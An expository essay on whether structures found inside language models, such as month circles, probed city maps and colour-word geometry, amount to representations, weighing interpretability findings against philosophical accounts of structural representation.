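# Do Neural Network Features That Mirror a Domain's Structure Represent It?

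## What it means for a network's features to mirror a domain

Inside some language models, the months of the year lie on a circle in calendar order, with December next to January. A language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found this circle, and another for the days of the week, in GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, and in Mistral 7B, a larger one from 2023. Other researchers have found historical years in order along a curve, and have used a simple formula to read the latitude and longitude of cities from a model's internal states. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace all of these patterns to regularities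 in how often words appear near one another.

Such findings belong to interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained network produces its outputs by examining its internal workings. Whether a circle of months shows that the network represents the calendar depends partly on what the researchers measured and partly on what "represents" means. The likeness could also come from chance, from patterns in text, or from how the researchers chose to look.

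### How researchers find structure inside a network

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for each word or word piece. The list has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 in Mistral 7B. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes the usual way to picture an activation, as a point in a space where each number gives the position along one axis. All descriptions of circles and maps inside networks refer to how near or far apart these points are.

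The meaning of "feature" is less settled. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety: A Review*, define features as the basic units of a network's representations, which cannot be split into simpler independent factors. Other researchers use the word for a property of the input, such as a curve in an image. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend distinguishing the two with terms from philosophy, calling the internal item the "vehicle" and what it encodes the "content". In what follows, "feature" always refers to a vehicle, meaning a direction, region or curved surface in activation space that varies with some property of the input.

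Features seldom line up with single neurons (the individual numbers in the list). One neuron may respond to pictures of both cats and cars, so researchers look for directions that run across many neurons. A circle needs at least two such directions. Engels and colleagues count a feature as truly two-dimensional only if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. A circle can't be split into independent parts, because knowing a point's position along one axis narrows its position along the other to at most two options.

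A probe is a small model that the analyst trains to predict a labelled property from activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. A nonlinear probe, typically a small neural network, can pick up more complex patterns, but it may do some of the computation itself. Engels and colleagues trained a linear probe with two outputs to predict the point (cos 2πm/12, sin 2πm/12) for month number m, the month's place on a circle with twelve equal steps. A probe with thousands of weights and only a few dozen examples can fit almost any labels, so they first reduced each activation to five numbers.

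Those five numbers came from principal components. The first principal component of a cloud of points is the direction along which the points spread out most, the second is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and so on. Most pictures of structure inside networks show only two principal components.

Training a probe requires labels, so an analyst has to decide in advance to look for a particular structure, such as the months of the year. A sparse autoencoder can be trained without labels. It is a second network that learns to rebuild activations by adding up directions from a large set, under a penalty that keeps the number of directions per activation small. Engels and colleagues grouped these directions by the angles between them, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results. They found the month circle in GPT-2 this way. The circle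 was usually clearest in the second and third principal components of its group. The first component tracked how strongly the group responded, and this strength set the circle's radius, so the full shape is closer to a cone and the circle is one view of it.

The evidence so far comes from observation. Researchers can also intervene by changing an activation while the network is running and checking whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Four months from January is", moved the activation for January to another month's place on the circle, and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In Mistral 7B and Meta's Llama 3 8B, the answer tended to change as if the prompt had named the other month. In the early layers, this intervention worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation.

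### Structural correspondence

Philosophers of mind have an exact definition of mirroring, which Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, sets out. Take a set of internal states with some relation V among them, and a set of items in the domain with some relation H among them. There is a structural correspondence between the two if there is a function f that assigns every state to an item, leaves no item out, and satisfies the following for every pair of states a and b:

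V(a, b) if and only if H(f(a), f(b))

For the months, V could be "is next to on the circle" and H "is next to in the calendar". The function f may send two states to the same item, as it would if "January" and "Jan." produced slightly different activations. V and H can also be different kinds of relation. Williams stresses that only the pattern has to carry over, so a distance in activation space can correspond to a length of time. Correspondences this loosely defined are very easy to find, so few philosophers think that one alone is enough for representation.

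Suppose a tiny network produces an activation of two numbers for each of four cities: Madrid (0, 0), Paris (2, 1), Berlin (4, 3) and Warsaw (6, 3). Let V be "has a smaller first number than" and H be "lies west of". The definition's condition then holds for every pair of cities, so the correspondence is exact, but it matches only their order. The first numbers rise in equal steps of 2, while the real gaps in longitude are about 6, 11 and 8 degrees. A match of distance would be a much stronger finding, because the internal gaps would have to be proportional to the real ones.

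Real activations rarely satisfy the condition for every pair, and researchers then report how close the match comes. A common tool is representational similarity analysis, which Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, introduced in neuroscience. Their problem was that nobody could say which unit of a computer model went with which channel of a brain recording. The method gets around this by comparing distances. The analyst lists the distance between every pair of items in each system, and then compares the two lists. For the four cities the lists look like this:

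| Pair | Distance on the ground (km) | Rank | Distance between activations | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin–Warsaw | 520 | 1 | 2.00 | 1 |
| Paris–Berlin | 880 | 2 | 2.83 | 3 |
| Paris–Madrid | 1,050 | 3 | 2.24 | 2 |
| Paris–Warsaw | 1,370 | 4 | 4.47 | 4 |
| Berlin–Madrid | 1,870 | 5 | 5.00 | 5 |
| Madrid–Warsaw | 2,290 | 6 | 6.71 | 6 |

The analyst then computes a rank correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. The formula for n pairs is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. The ranks differ for only two pairs, by one each, so the result is 1 − 12/210, or about 0.94.

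That score is high, but the activations still put Paris closer to Madrid than to Berlin, which is wrong. The score also depends only on the order of the distances, so making the longest one ten times longer wouldn't change it. And because there are only 24 ways to pair four activations with four cities, even a perfect score would have at least a 1 in 24 chance of arising from a random pairing. Studies with more items give stronger evidence. Williams describes a 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues that compared activations for colour words with a standard coordinate system for perceived colour and found a statistically significant but modest match.

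A correspondence is also shown only for the items tested. Seven weekdays give seven points, and the analyst draws the ring through them. Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" shifts Mistral's activation slightly towards Tuesday, which suggested that the ring might be a continuous scale of time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, measured the shift in Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times moved a weekday's activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to sit in a circle. This result leaves the order of the days intact but casts doubt on whether the ring is a continuous scale.

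### Four claims behind one word

Williams and colleagues note that machine-learning researchers sometimes call any intermediate activation pattern a "representation", whether or not it has a clear job of encoding something. A sentence such as "the model represents the months on a circle" can therefore make any of four claims:

- The month is *decodable*: a probe can predict it from the activations.
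- The calendar is *mirrored*: relations among the activations match relations among the months.
- The match is *used*: the relations among the activations affect the network's processing, and their accuracy helps explain why the network succeeds at its task. This is an exploited correspondence.
- The activations are *about* the months: they stand for them, partly because of the match. This is a representational correspondence.

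A probe can decode a property from a network's features even when those features don't mirror the domain's structure. If a network represented each month as a vector of the same length, at right angles to the other eleven, a probe could identify the month every time. But all twelve points would be equally far apart, so the distances between them would not reflect the calendar's order.

It is harder to show that a network mirrors a structure without using it, but GPT-2 may be an example. Engels and colleagues gave three models 144 problems of the form "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B got 143 right and Mistral 7B got 125. GPT-2, which also has the month circle, got 10, while guessing among the twelve months would get about 12. GPT-2's circle therefore doesn't enable it to do calendar arithmetic, though it could serve some other purpose that this test doesn't measure.

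A system can use the parts of a structure without using the relations between them, which Artiga illustrates with a map of Europe. Someone could use the map knowing only that each dot corresponds to a city, but a traveller planning a route from Paris to Berlin also relies on the distances and connections between the dots. Similarly, an experiment may show that a network uses its activation for January without showing that it uses January's position relative to March. Only evidence that it uses these relative positions bears on whether it exploits the circle.

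Aboutness is the most demanding of the four. Cognitive scientists posit representations, which Martínez (2025) describes in *Mental Representation* as internal entities that "stand for, or are about" other things. A street map of Paris is about Paris even where it gets a street wrong. Evidence that a network uses an internal state doesn't settle what that state is about, because one internal structure can match several things. If the way people write about colours has the same structure as the colours themselves, a network's colour geometry will match both. Williams points out that the network might then be exploiting only the match with the text.

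### Four positions

Researchers and philosophers disagree about which claims on this list the evidence supports. Some hold that a sufficiently rich match between features and domain is already strong evidence that the network represents the domain, provided nobody built the match into the network. Others hold that a correspondence represents nothing until the network uses it in a way that helps explain the network's success. A third group holds that the features mirror the statistics of text and resemble the world only because text does. The most sceptical hold that much of the structure comes from the analyst, who chooses the items, labels, probe and projection.

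The four are compatible on some points. Someone could accept that the month circle comes from word statistics and still think that Mistral 7B uses it to represent the months, since the model's answer changes when researchers move a point around the circle.

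## The case that mirrored structure shows representation

Researchers who read a mirrored structure as a representation are making an inference to the best explanation. They accept the hypothesis that would best account for the evidence, as a doctor does in diagnosing measles from a rash and a fever. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, described two hypotheses about what a language model learns from text. It might learn a vast collection of correlations with no coherent picture behind them. Or it might learn a compact model of whatever process produced the text, which they call a world model. The argument for a world model has four premises:

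- Nobody gave the network the structure as something to learn.
- The structure is compact, taking up only a few directions in activation space.
- It extends to items that the analyst left out when training the probe.
- It becomes clearer in deeper layers and in larger models.

A network that had stored thousands of unconnected facts would be unlikely to show all four, so if a network does show them, the best explanation is that it has modelled the domain. The main evidence comes from three studies published between 2021 and 2024. They used models that are now old, and other researchers have since re-tested much of what they found.

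### Colour words

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) chose colour as a test because it already has a good map, the CIELAB colour space. Every colour in this space has three coordinates, for lightness, red against green, and blue against yellow. The distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look. The team took 330 colour samples that 51 English speakers had named in an earlier study and kept the 18 most common colour words. They placed each word at the average position of the samples people had given that name.

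They then looked at the same words in BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, language models from 2018 to 2020 that learn by restoring missing words or spotting replaced ones. They put each word into 366 sentences with fixed patterns, such as "the skirt is red", and averaged the activations. They used representational similarity analysis to test whether words for similar colours had similar activations. The score was Kendall's τ, the share of comparisons on which two rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree. BERT's best layer reached 0.24, so the rankings agreed on about 62% of comparisons. When the team shuffled the colours among the words, no significant match remained.

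This study supports the premise about scale. The best score was 0.08 in the smallest BERT, 0.16 in the base version and 0.24 in the large one, although it didn't rise at every step in between.

The evidence for compactness is weaker. The team fitted a linear map from activations to the coordinates of the 330 samples, and 30 to 40 of the roughly 1,000 dimensions were enough to explain about 70% of the variation. But they computed each sample's activation by averaging the activations of the words people had used for it, weighted by how many people used each word. Those weights already vary with colour, so the map could recover much of the colour space even from arbitrary word activations. This may be why BERT, ELECTRA and much simpler word vectors all scored between 0.70 and 0.78 on this test.

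Abdou and colleagues point out that people blind from birth have a good grasp of which colours are alike. Language can evidently carry some of this structure, so a network without eyes could learn it too. It may not need much modelling to do so, since fastText, a static word embedding, scored 0.23 on the similarity test, almost the same as BERT.

### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark took the idea of a world model literally and tried to extract a map. They compiled six lists of names with known coordinates or dates, and ran every name through the models of Meta's Llama 2 family, which have between 7 and 70 billion adjustable weights. They recorded the activation at the last word piece of each name and trained a linear probe on it. The probe's weights W are those that minimise

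‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

where A holds the activations, one row per name, and Y holds the true coordinates or dates. The second term penalises large weights, which limits how much the probe can memorise. The main score is R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, and always guessing the average scores about 0. All the scores below are for names outside the probe's training set.

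| Names | Number | R², 7B model | R², 70B model | Error, block included (70B) | Error, block left out (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
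| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The R² columns come from a layer 60% of the way through each model. Scores rose steadily over the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and the largest model did best on every list. A nonlinear probe scored only slightly higher than the linear one, with 0.926 against 0.911 on world places in the 70B model. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the coordinates lie along straight directions, or at least that a linear probe can read them that way. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) has since fitted curved features to the US places and release dates in Llama 2 7B, so the straight directions may be only part of the representation's shape.

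Asking the model for a place's latitude and longitude barely changed the probe's score. Gurnee and Tegmark reason that many different questions could follow a name, so training favours activations that are useful for answering any of them. But putting ten random word pieces in front of the name lowered the score considerably, and writing the name in capitals lowered it somewhat.

The last two columns of the table address a serious objection, which Gurnee and Tegmark raised themselves. Suppose the model only stores which country each place is in, with a separate direction for each country. A probe could then produce a fairly good world map by weighting each country's direction by that country's latitude and longitude, but the geography would come entirely from the labels used to train the probe.

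To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out whole blocks of data, such as a country, a US state or a century, and then used the probe to place the missing items. The error for each item is the share of all items whose predictions land closer to its true position than its own prediction does, and random guessing gives 0.5. Leaving out a block made little difference for dates. For world places, the error more than doubled but stayed far below chance, while for New York it came close to chance. The probe tended to put a missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has coordinates of its own, which the probe learns to convert into ours. They concede that a hierarchy of membership features, with regions that cross national borders, could produce the same result.

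They also found single neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe's. When they fixed one such "time neuron" at different values, Llama 2 7B changed its prediction of the decade in which a famous song, film or book appeared. Switching off a "space neuron" made the model worse at predicting "Europe" after phrases such as "one of the oldest cities in". But when they switched off another space neuron, the ten passages where predictions worsened most were all about climate. Climate varies with latitude, so a neuron's activation can correlate closely with location even if the neuron is responding to something else.

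Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that these features belong to a fuller causal model of the world, but say they have not shown this. They also knew that earlier researchers had used co-occurrence statistics to recover rough coordinates, though only for a few hundred well-known cities and with weaker correlations. Later re-analyses have used static word embeddings to test how large that gap is.

### Circles found without labels

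Gurnee and Tegmark trained their probes on labels, so the map may come from the probes rather than the model. The circles of days and months are less open to this objection, because Engels and colleagues found them in GPT-2 with a sparse autoencoder and no labels. They scored all 1,000 groups of the autoencoder's directions by how hard each group was to split into simpler parts. The days of the week ranked 9th, the years of the twentieth century 15th and the months 28th.

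The search still depended on people to recognise what it found. The team picked out the three groups by eye before checking their scores, and the months fell to 105th under a second ranking method. They also could not explain why they could interpret so few of the other groups. Even so, the circles are the best evidence that an ordered structure can be present before anyone trains a probe to find it. They are also compact, since each lies mostly in a plane. Later interventions have tested whether models compute with the circles.

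All this makes coincidence an unlikely explanation. But the four premises do little to exclude the possibility, which Williams raised for colour, that only the match with the text matters to how the network works. A pattern in text could also be compact, extend to cities left out of the probe's training and be clearer in a larger model.

### Convergence between networks

Researchers can test this possibility with vision models that learn from images alone and never see the text. If a vision model and a language model arranged things in the same way, a natural explanation would be that both arrangements reflect the world that pictures and text depict.

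In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that neural networks are converging. They reported that as vision and language models grow, their measures of the distance between items become more alike. They proposed that the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compared to Plato's ideal forms. On this view, as *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes it, images, text and brain activity are all projections of one reality. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, writes that if networks discover real patterns, we should expect different designs to converge. Inferring from convergence that networks have discovered real patterns is less secure, because they could also converge by learning from overlapping data.

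Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each one, they found the ten nearest images in a vision model and the ten nearest captions in a language model, and counted how many of those captions belonged to those images. They also used measures that compare the arrangement of all the items at once.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons why large models can look alike by chance. Larger models have longer activation vectors, which raise overall similarity scores when the number of items is fixed, even if two networks have nothing in common. Larger models also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so the best match expected by chance rises with the number of pairs.

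The remedy is to shuffle the captions among the images many times and repeat the whole search after each shuffle. Let τ be the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed. A raw score s then becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. If τ were 0.25, a raw score of 0.30 would shrink to about 0.07.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between one widely used overall measure and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the calibrated scores no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for the count of shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Networks are converging on which items are close together, but not on how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues say that this refines the Platonic hypothesis rather than refuting it.

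In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) doubt that vision and language models agree closely even about which items are neighbours. In a collection of 1,024 items, an item can count as one of the ten nearest neighbours simply because nothing closer is available. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the share of neighbours that matched between vision and language models fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. Pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, still shared between 35% and 62% of their neighbours on the enlarged collections. With more items to choose from, a vision model might match a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with one about the same make of car.

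The agreement between vision and language stayed stable when the neighbourhood was always the nearest 1% of the collection, and so grew with it. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details differently. They also tested whether more capable language models still match vision models better. Recent models don't continue this earlier trend when capability is measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge, but they partly do when it is measured by tests closer to next-word prediction.

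The agreement that survives is too coarse to support the claim about maps. Models can agree that cars resemble other cars more than they resemble cats without agreeing about the distances between cities. Koepke and colleagues also note that overlap in internet data would lead us to expect shared broad categories. The case for world models depends most on finer structure, where language models match one another closely but match vision models much less. We would expect this pattern if much of the finer structure came from the text.

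### From representation to understanding

Some philosophers defend the broader claim that networks with such internal models understand their subject matter to some degree. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) sets three conditions for understanding. The system must have an internal model that tracks real patterns in its target, stable principles must connect the model to the target, and the model must support reliable prediction. Freeborn counts a pattern as real if some finite description of it is shorter than a list of the data and supports predictions well above chance. On this account, compactness and success with new cases are part of understanding itself, so the premises about them support the case more strongly than they would if these features were only signs of understanding.

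Understanding in this sense comes in degrees, and Freeborn argues that deep learning often achieves it in a "fractured" form, made up of locally reliable pieces with few unifying principles. But he sets language models aside. For them, he thinks we must first ask whether they understand language, and then whether that gives them any understanding of the world. His account therefore supports the form of the argument but doesn't settle whether Llama 2 understands geography.

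Beckmann and Queloz (2026) bring the case closer to language models by proposing indicators for when a system understands concepts and principles. In *Map Users and Mapmakers*, Wu (2026) examines those indicators and AI researcher Andrew Ng's claim that a network trained on the board game Othello is evidence that language models build world models. Wu grants for the sake of argument that a system's internal map has real content and guides its reasoning, and asks what else follows.

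Two systems could have the same map of six places and the same procedure for finding routes. They would give identical answers to every question about that map, including new ones. But if both received a full report of which places are connected in a new environment, one might draw a new map from it while the other could only keep using the old one. No test on the original map could have revealed this difference. Similarly, even if Llama 2's activations represent where the world's cities are, that wouldn't show that the model could work out the layout of an unfamiliar city from a description of its streets.

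## The case that a correspondence must be used before it represents

Under a loose enough definition, a match between features and domain is never unlikely, so it doesn't need explaining in the way the argument for world models assumes. The mathematician Max Newman (1928) showed this in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, a reply to Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we can know only the structure of the unperceived world, meaning the pattern of relations among its parts. Newman pointed out that any collection of things can be organised into any structure if it has the right number of members, so if structure were all we knew, we would know only how many things there are.

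Take four neurons, A, B, C and D, and pair them in that order with Madrid, Paris, Berlin and Warsaw. Let the relation H among the cities be "lies west of". It holds for six ordered pairs, such as Madrid and Paris. To get a matching relation V among the neurons, write down the six corresponding pairs:

V = {(A, B), (A, C), (A, D), (B, C), (B, D), (C, D)}

We can then stipulate that V holds between two neurons exactly when their pair is on the list. V now holds between two neurons if and only if H holds between their cities, so the neurons meet the definition of structural correspondence. This requires no measurements, and the neurons could be dead or in four different animals. Pairing the neurons with the cities differently would only require a different list. Four neurons form twelve ordered pairs of distinct neurons, so there are 2¹², or 4,096, possible lists, which cover every pattern that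 a relation between different members of a group of four can have.

### What natural relations repair

The obvious fix is to accept only relations that exist whether or not anyone lists them, such as distance in activation space. Newman himself held that claims about structure become informative when they are about the structure of a specific relation.

The repair works only if something also fixes which neuron is paired with which city. Suppose V is "fires faster than", and the four neurons fire at different rates. An analyst who can pair neurons with cities at will can always match the neurons' order from fastest to slowest to the cities' order from west to east. In studies of language models, the prompts remove this freedom, because the activation at the word "Paris" has to be paired with Paris. Matching the order by luck is then quite possible with four cities, but with 20 the chance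 is only about one in 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Matching the distances by luck is even less likely.

Newman's construction therefore doesn't make the circle of months or the map of cities trivial, since both involve a real relation and a pairing that the prompts supply. But an analyst who searches through many layers, directions and measures of distance regains some of the freedom to choose a relation and pairing that fit.

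A real relation and a good match are still not enough for representation. Newman described a group of four people in which A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, while the other two pairs are strangers. Acquaintance is a real relation, and it gives the group the same cyclical structure as the four seasons, but the four people don't represent the seasons. One could require the relation to be important, but Newman thought it much harder to separate important relations from trivial ones than to separate real relations from invented ones. Philosophers of mind have since proposed that a relation inside a system is important if the system uses it.

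### Accounts built on use

These accounts take maps as their model. Everyone agrees that a map represents a territory, and a traveller succeeds with it because its marks are arranged in the same way as the places. If a brain uses an internal mechanism in the same way, it has a good claim to be a representation too. Artiga finds this reasoning in Robert Cummins's *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996) and in later work by William Ramsey.

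In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), Ramsey also wanted a definition that would exclude detectors. A detector is a mechanism that responds to one kind of stimulus and produces one kind of effect, as a thermostat does. If every detector counts as a representation, critics can object that calling something a representation no longer explains anything. Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski (2017) argued that structural representations are different because the match between the internal relation and the external one is itself causally relevant to success. This suggests an experiment, which Artiga adopts as a test. Strengthening the match should make the system do better at its task, and weakening it should make the system do worse.

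Artiga applies the test to bees. Suppose a child paints the flowers in a garden pink, and the bees nearby learn to associate pink with nectar. Other bees beside a field of sunflowers learn to associate yellow with nectar. Both groups have a strong internal link between a colour and food, but only the second group's link matches a lasting causal connection in the world. When the paint disappears, the first group forages badly.

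Nicholas Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), added the requirement that some downstream process respond to the relation between the internal states, as well as to the states themselves. In an example from his earlier work, neurons differ slightly in colour, and their relative hues happen to match some relation among things in the environment. Hue is a natural relation, but no process in the brain uses the difference in colour between two neurons, so the hues represent nothing.

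In Shea's example of a rat's place cells, the correspondence is used, unlike in the case of the hues. Each of these neurons in the hippocampus fires mostly when the rat is in one particular spot. Cells for nearby spots tend to activate each other, even though they aren't near each other in the brain. Before the rat sets off, the cells along a route can fire in the order it will pass through their locations. Shea supposes that the rat chooses the shortest route by picking the shortest such sequence. If so, co-activation affects what the rat does, and the rat gets home sooner because co-activation matches real proximity.

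An orderly layout can also arise for a good reason without being useful as a map. In the primary visual cortex, neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring points in the visual field. One hypothesis is that this saves energy by keeping cells that need strong connections close together. Artiga argues that if this were the only reason for the layout, a surgeon could in principle move some of the cells, keep all their connections, and leave vision as good as before. An orderly layout inside a trained network might likewise be a by-product of efficient learning.

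Shea's account also needs a standard of success that doesn't depend on an observer's opinion. He bases it on the behaviour's history. A behaviour succeeds when it produces the kind of outcome that helped to establish it through natural selection, the system's own survival or learning from feedback. For example, frogs snap at small black things in the air. The habit persists because those things have usually been flies, so a frog that catches a pellet has failed.

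### Two tests for a language model

Williams turns Shea's account into two tests that researchers could apply to a language model. The first, which he calls causal sensitivity, requires that the internal relation itself, such as the distance or difference between two activations, affects later processing. The second, which he calls success relevance, requires that the model's success depends on how closely that relation matches the domain.

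Causal sensitivity to a structure that mirrors a domain isn't enough to represent that domain. Williams imagines a frog whose brain is sensitive to distances in the activation space of its neurons. By chance, those distances match the distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy. The asteroids have nothing to do with whether the frog catches flies, so the match doesn't explain the frog's success, and its brain doesn't represent the asteroids.

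A researcher could test success relevance in a model with a map of cities by shifting the activations so that their distances fit the real distances better or worse, and measuring the effect on the model's answers. The researcher would have to do the same for rival structures, such as the statistics of the text that mentions those cities, because a drop in performance might otherwise come from a worse match with those statistics. Philosophers also disagree about what should count as success for a model that handles only text.

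Causal sensitivity to relations between activations is easy to confuse with sensitivity to individual activations. Researchers often change one activation and watch the output. This shows that the activation matters, but not that relations between activations matter, as Williams says of a well-known 2022 study by Meng and colleagues.

Suppose a network stores its calendar arithmetic as a lookup table with 144 entries, one for each combination of a month and a number. If January's activation is replaced with March's, the network's answer to "Four months from January is" changes from May to July. A network that computed the answer by moving around a circle would respond the same way. But the lookup table requires only that the twelve activations be distinct, and it would work just as well if the months were arranged in alphabetical order. Engels and colleagues' intervention on the month circle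 does not by itself rule out a lookup table, because they moved January's activation to positions that other months already occupy.

To test whether a network uses the relation between activations or looks up each activation separately, a researcher has to vary the relation and the individual activations independently. Suppose a network computes which of two cities is further north by subtracting one activation from the other. Adding the same large vector to both activations would preserve their difference, so the answer should stay the same. A lookup table would have no entry for the shifted activations and would probably fail. Lengthening or reversing the difference should also change the subtracting network's answer in a predictable way, even at positions that no real city occupies.

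The result would hold only for the relation tested. Williams cites evidence that some models add vectors when they name capital cities, but notes that this does not establish whether they are sensitive to distance in general or to one region of activation space lying inside another.

### Harding's three criteria

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) is the most detailed attempt to turn philosophical conditions on representation into network experiments. She begins with a kind of explanation researchers already give. Suppose BERT has been trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". Someone suggests that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. To check this, we need to know what it would mean for BERT to represent or misrepresent a word's part of speech.

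Harding divides a network into an upstream part, which turns an input s into an activation h(s), and a downstream part, which turns h(s) into an output. A task is a set of inputs together with a measure of how good each output is. She then gives three criteria for saying that the activations represent some property Z of the input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, restate each one with a matching test:

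- **Information.** The activations carry information about Z. A researcher can test this by training a probe. In formal terms, the mutual information I(h(s); Z) has to be high enough, where mutual information measures how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the property.
- **Use.** The network uses this information to perform its task. If a researcher removes the information from the activations, performance should fall.
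- **Misrepresentation.** An activation can get Z wrong. A researcher can copy the information from an input that has the property into the activation for one that lacks it. The network should then become more likely to treat the second input as having the property.

For BERT, Z would be the part of speech. The activations would represent it only if a probe could recover it from them, removing it made BERT's judgements of grammar worse, and giving a noun the activation pattern of a verb made BERT process the noun as a verb.

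The criterion of use rules out information that only the analyst can access. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares concepts of representation across several sciences, makes a similar argument about brains. A state in one brain area may be formatted for easy decoding, but if no other area can receive it, it plays no part in producing or explaining behaviour.

In practice, it is hard to remove one piece of information without disturbing others. The "space neuron" in Llama 2 that turned out to follow climate illustrates the problem, since erasing latitude from the model's activations could easily erase climate too. Williams and colleagues report that Harding finds a similar fault in iterative null space projection, which repeatedly removes the directions a linear probe relies on. The method can't separate the information the researcher wants to remove from other information that varies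 with it.

Harding includes misrepresentation because researchers want to explain a network's failures as well as its successes. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a small network that compares the relation within one pair of items with the relation within another. One of its internal states carries information about whether two faces show the same expression. When this state takes the value for "same" although the expressions differ, it is natural to say that the network misrepresents them, and this helps explain why it gives the wrong label.

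*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding's criteria apply only relative to a task, which makes claims about representation less general and so less explanatory. It also argues that misrepresentation doesn't belong among the criteria, because representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. Harding offers her criteria as building blocks for a theory and doesn't claim that they are strictly necessary and sufficient, so she could concede some of this. For mirrored structure, though, tying the claim to a task is an advantage, because it lets us deny that GPT-2 uses its month circle for calendar arithmetic while leaving open whether it uses the circle for something else.

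A network can meet all three criteria without any mirroring. In the imagined network, the twelve month vectors are all at right angles, and a probe could tell them apart. The network would represent the months by Harding's standard if removing the vectors ruined its answers and swapping two of them produced predictable mistakes. Her criteria therefore suit the claim that a feature represents January, but the claim that a circle represents the calendar also needs Williams's tests.

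Even the network that compares faces isn't an example of structural representation, because it represents a relation, sameness of expression, with a single internal state. In a structural representation, a relation between two internal states would represent that sameness.

### Is structural representation a distinct kind?

Some critics accept that use matters but deny that it separates maps from detectors. In 2020 Nirshberg and Shapiro argued that the two differ only in degree. Facchin argued in 2021 that structural representations fail what Ramsey called the job description challenge, the demand to show that an internal state functions as a representation. According to Artiga, both objections draw on the claim that simple detectors already satisfy the usual definition of structural representation.

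His example is a cell in a cricket's ear that helps it escape from bats. Suppose the cell fires 50 times as fast when it detects ultrasound as when it doesn't, and that ultrasound has 20,000 times the frequency of ordinary background noise. The relation "50 times as fast" between the cell's states then matches the relation "20,000 times the frequency" between the sounds. The cricket also survives because its cell is in the right state at the right time. The cell therefore seems to be a structural representation, which is the result Ramsey wanted to avoid.

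Artiga replies that the cricket uses the two states without using the relation between them. If a drug made the active cell fire 100 times as fast as the resting one, the cricket would escape just as often, as long as each state still went with the same sounds. Changing the relations between activity levels would also make no difference in a light-sensitive cell with many levels, as long as each level still went with one brightness and had the same effects downstream. Both mechanisms work like the lookup table for months.

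This answers the critics only if "structural representation" means something stricter than they assumed. Artiga distinguishes five readings, each of which adds a condition to the one before:

| Condition added | Mechanism that meets it |
|---|---|
| The match explains how the system uses its individual states | The cricket's ultrasound cell |
| The system also relies on relations among its states matching relations in the world | A bee's learned link between a colour and nectar |
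| Some component responds to the relation between states | Neurons that fire in step to mark features of the same object |
| The system performs several mathematical operations on the states | An insect that finds food by comparing a remembered view with its current one |
| The system can work offline, without current input from what it represents | A rat that plans a route with its place cells |

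He thinks philosophers have often talked past one another because they had different readings in mind. The remedy is to choose one and say which. Shea's account corresponds to the third row, and Williams's test of causal sensitivity checks for the condition that row adds.

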